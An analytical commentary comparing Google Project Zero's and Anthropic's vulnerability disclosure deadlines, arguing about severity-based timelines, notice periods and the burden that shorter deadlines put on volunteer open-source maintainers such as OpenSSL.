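If Google's Project Zero reports a flaw on 1 March 2027, it will publish on 30 April, with or without a patch. For a serious flaw reported the same day, Anthropic will publish on 31 March if there is no patch. A maintainer who can't produce a fix quickly therefore gets twice as long from Google as from Anthropic, unless Anthropic grants an extension. A maintainer who patches on day 20 gets only ten more days from Google than from Anthropic.

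The two also disagree about severity. Silvanovich argued that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so it shouldn't change the deadline. Severity is also hard to agree on. For example, OpenSSL gave a low rating to the flaw that AISLE and Anthropic both found, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical. But Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws does at least encourage volunteers who can't fix everything to start with those, though if they fall behind, the most dangerous flaws become public first.

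Project Zero moved gradually because vendors told it they feared a sudden change would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. They also expected companies to fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more serious ones reported by others. Some vendors might also stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible.

These concerns apply at least as much to volunteers, who can't hire more engineers. A maintainer facing Anthropic's 30-day deadline might well postpone fixing a worse flaw that a stranger reported without a deadline. Yet Anthropic gave only 46 days' notice of its new deadlines, while Project Zero is taking almost 14 months to shorten its own to 30 days. Anthropic did not mention consulting maintainers in its announcement, though it may have done so privately.

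Anthropic's rules are gentler in other ways. They keep a waiting period after the patch and exempt findings that no person has reviewed, which fits Silvanovich's view that vendors may reasonably treat poor reports differently. They also allow extensions, but a maintainer has to ask for one and can't be sure of getting it. A 60-day deadline for 2027 would have been a better first step. OpenSSL could have met it without asking for more time for all eight of the Anthropic-reported flaws fixed in the June release.
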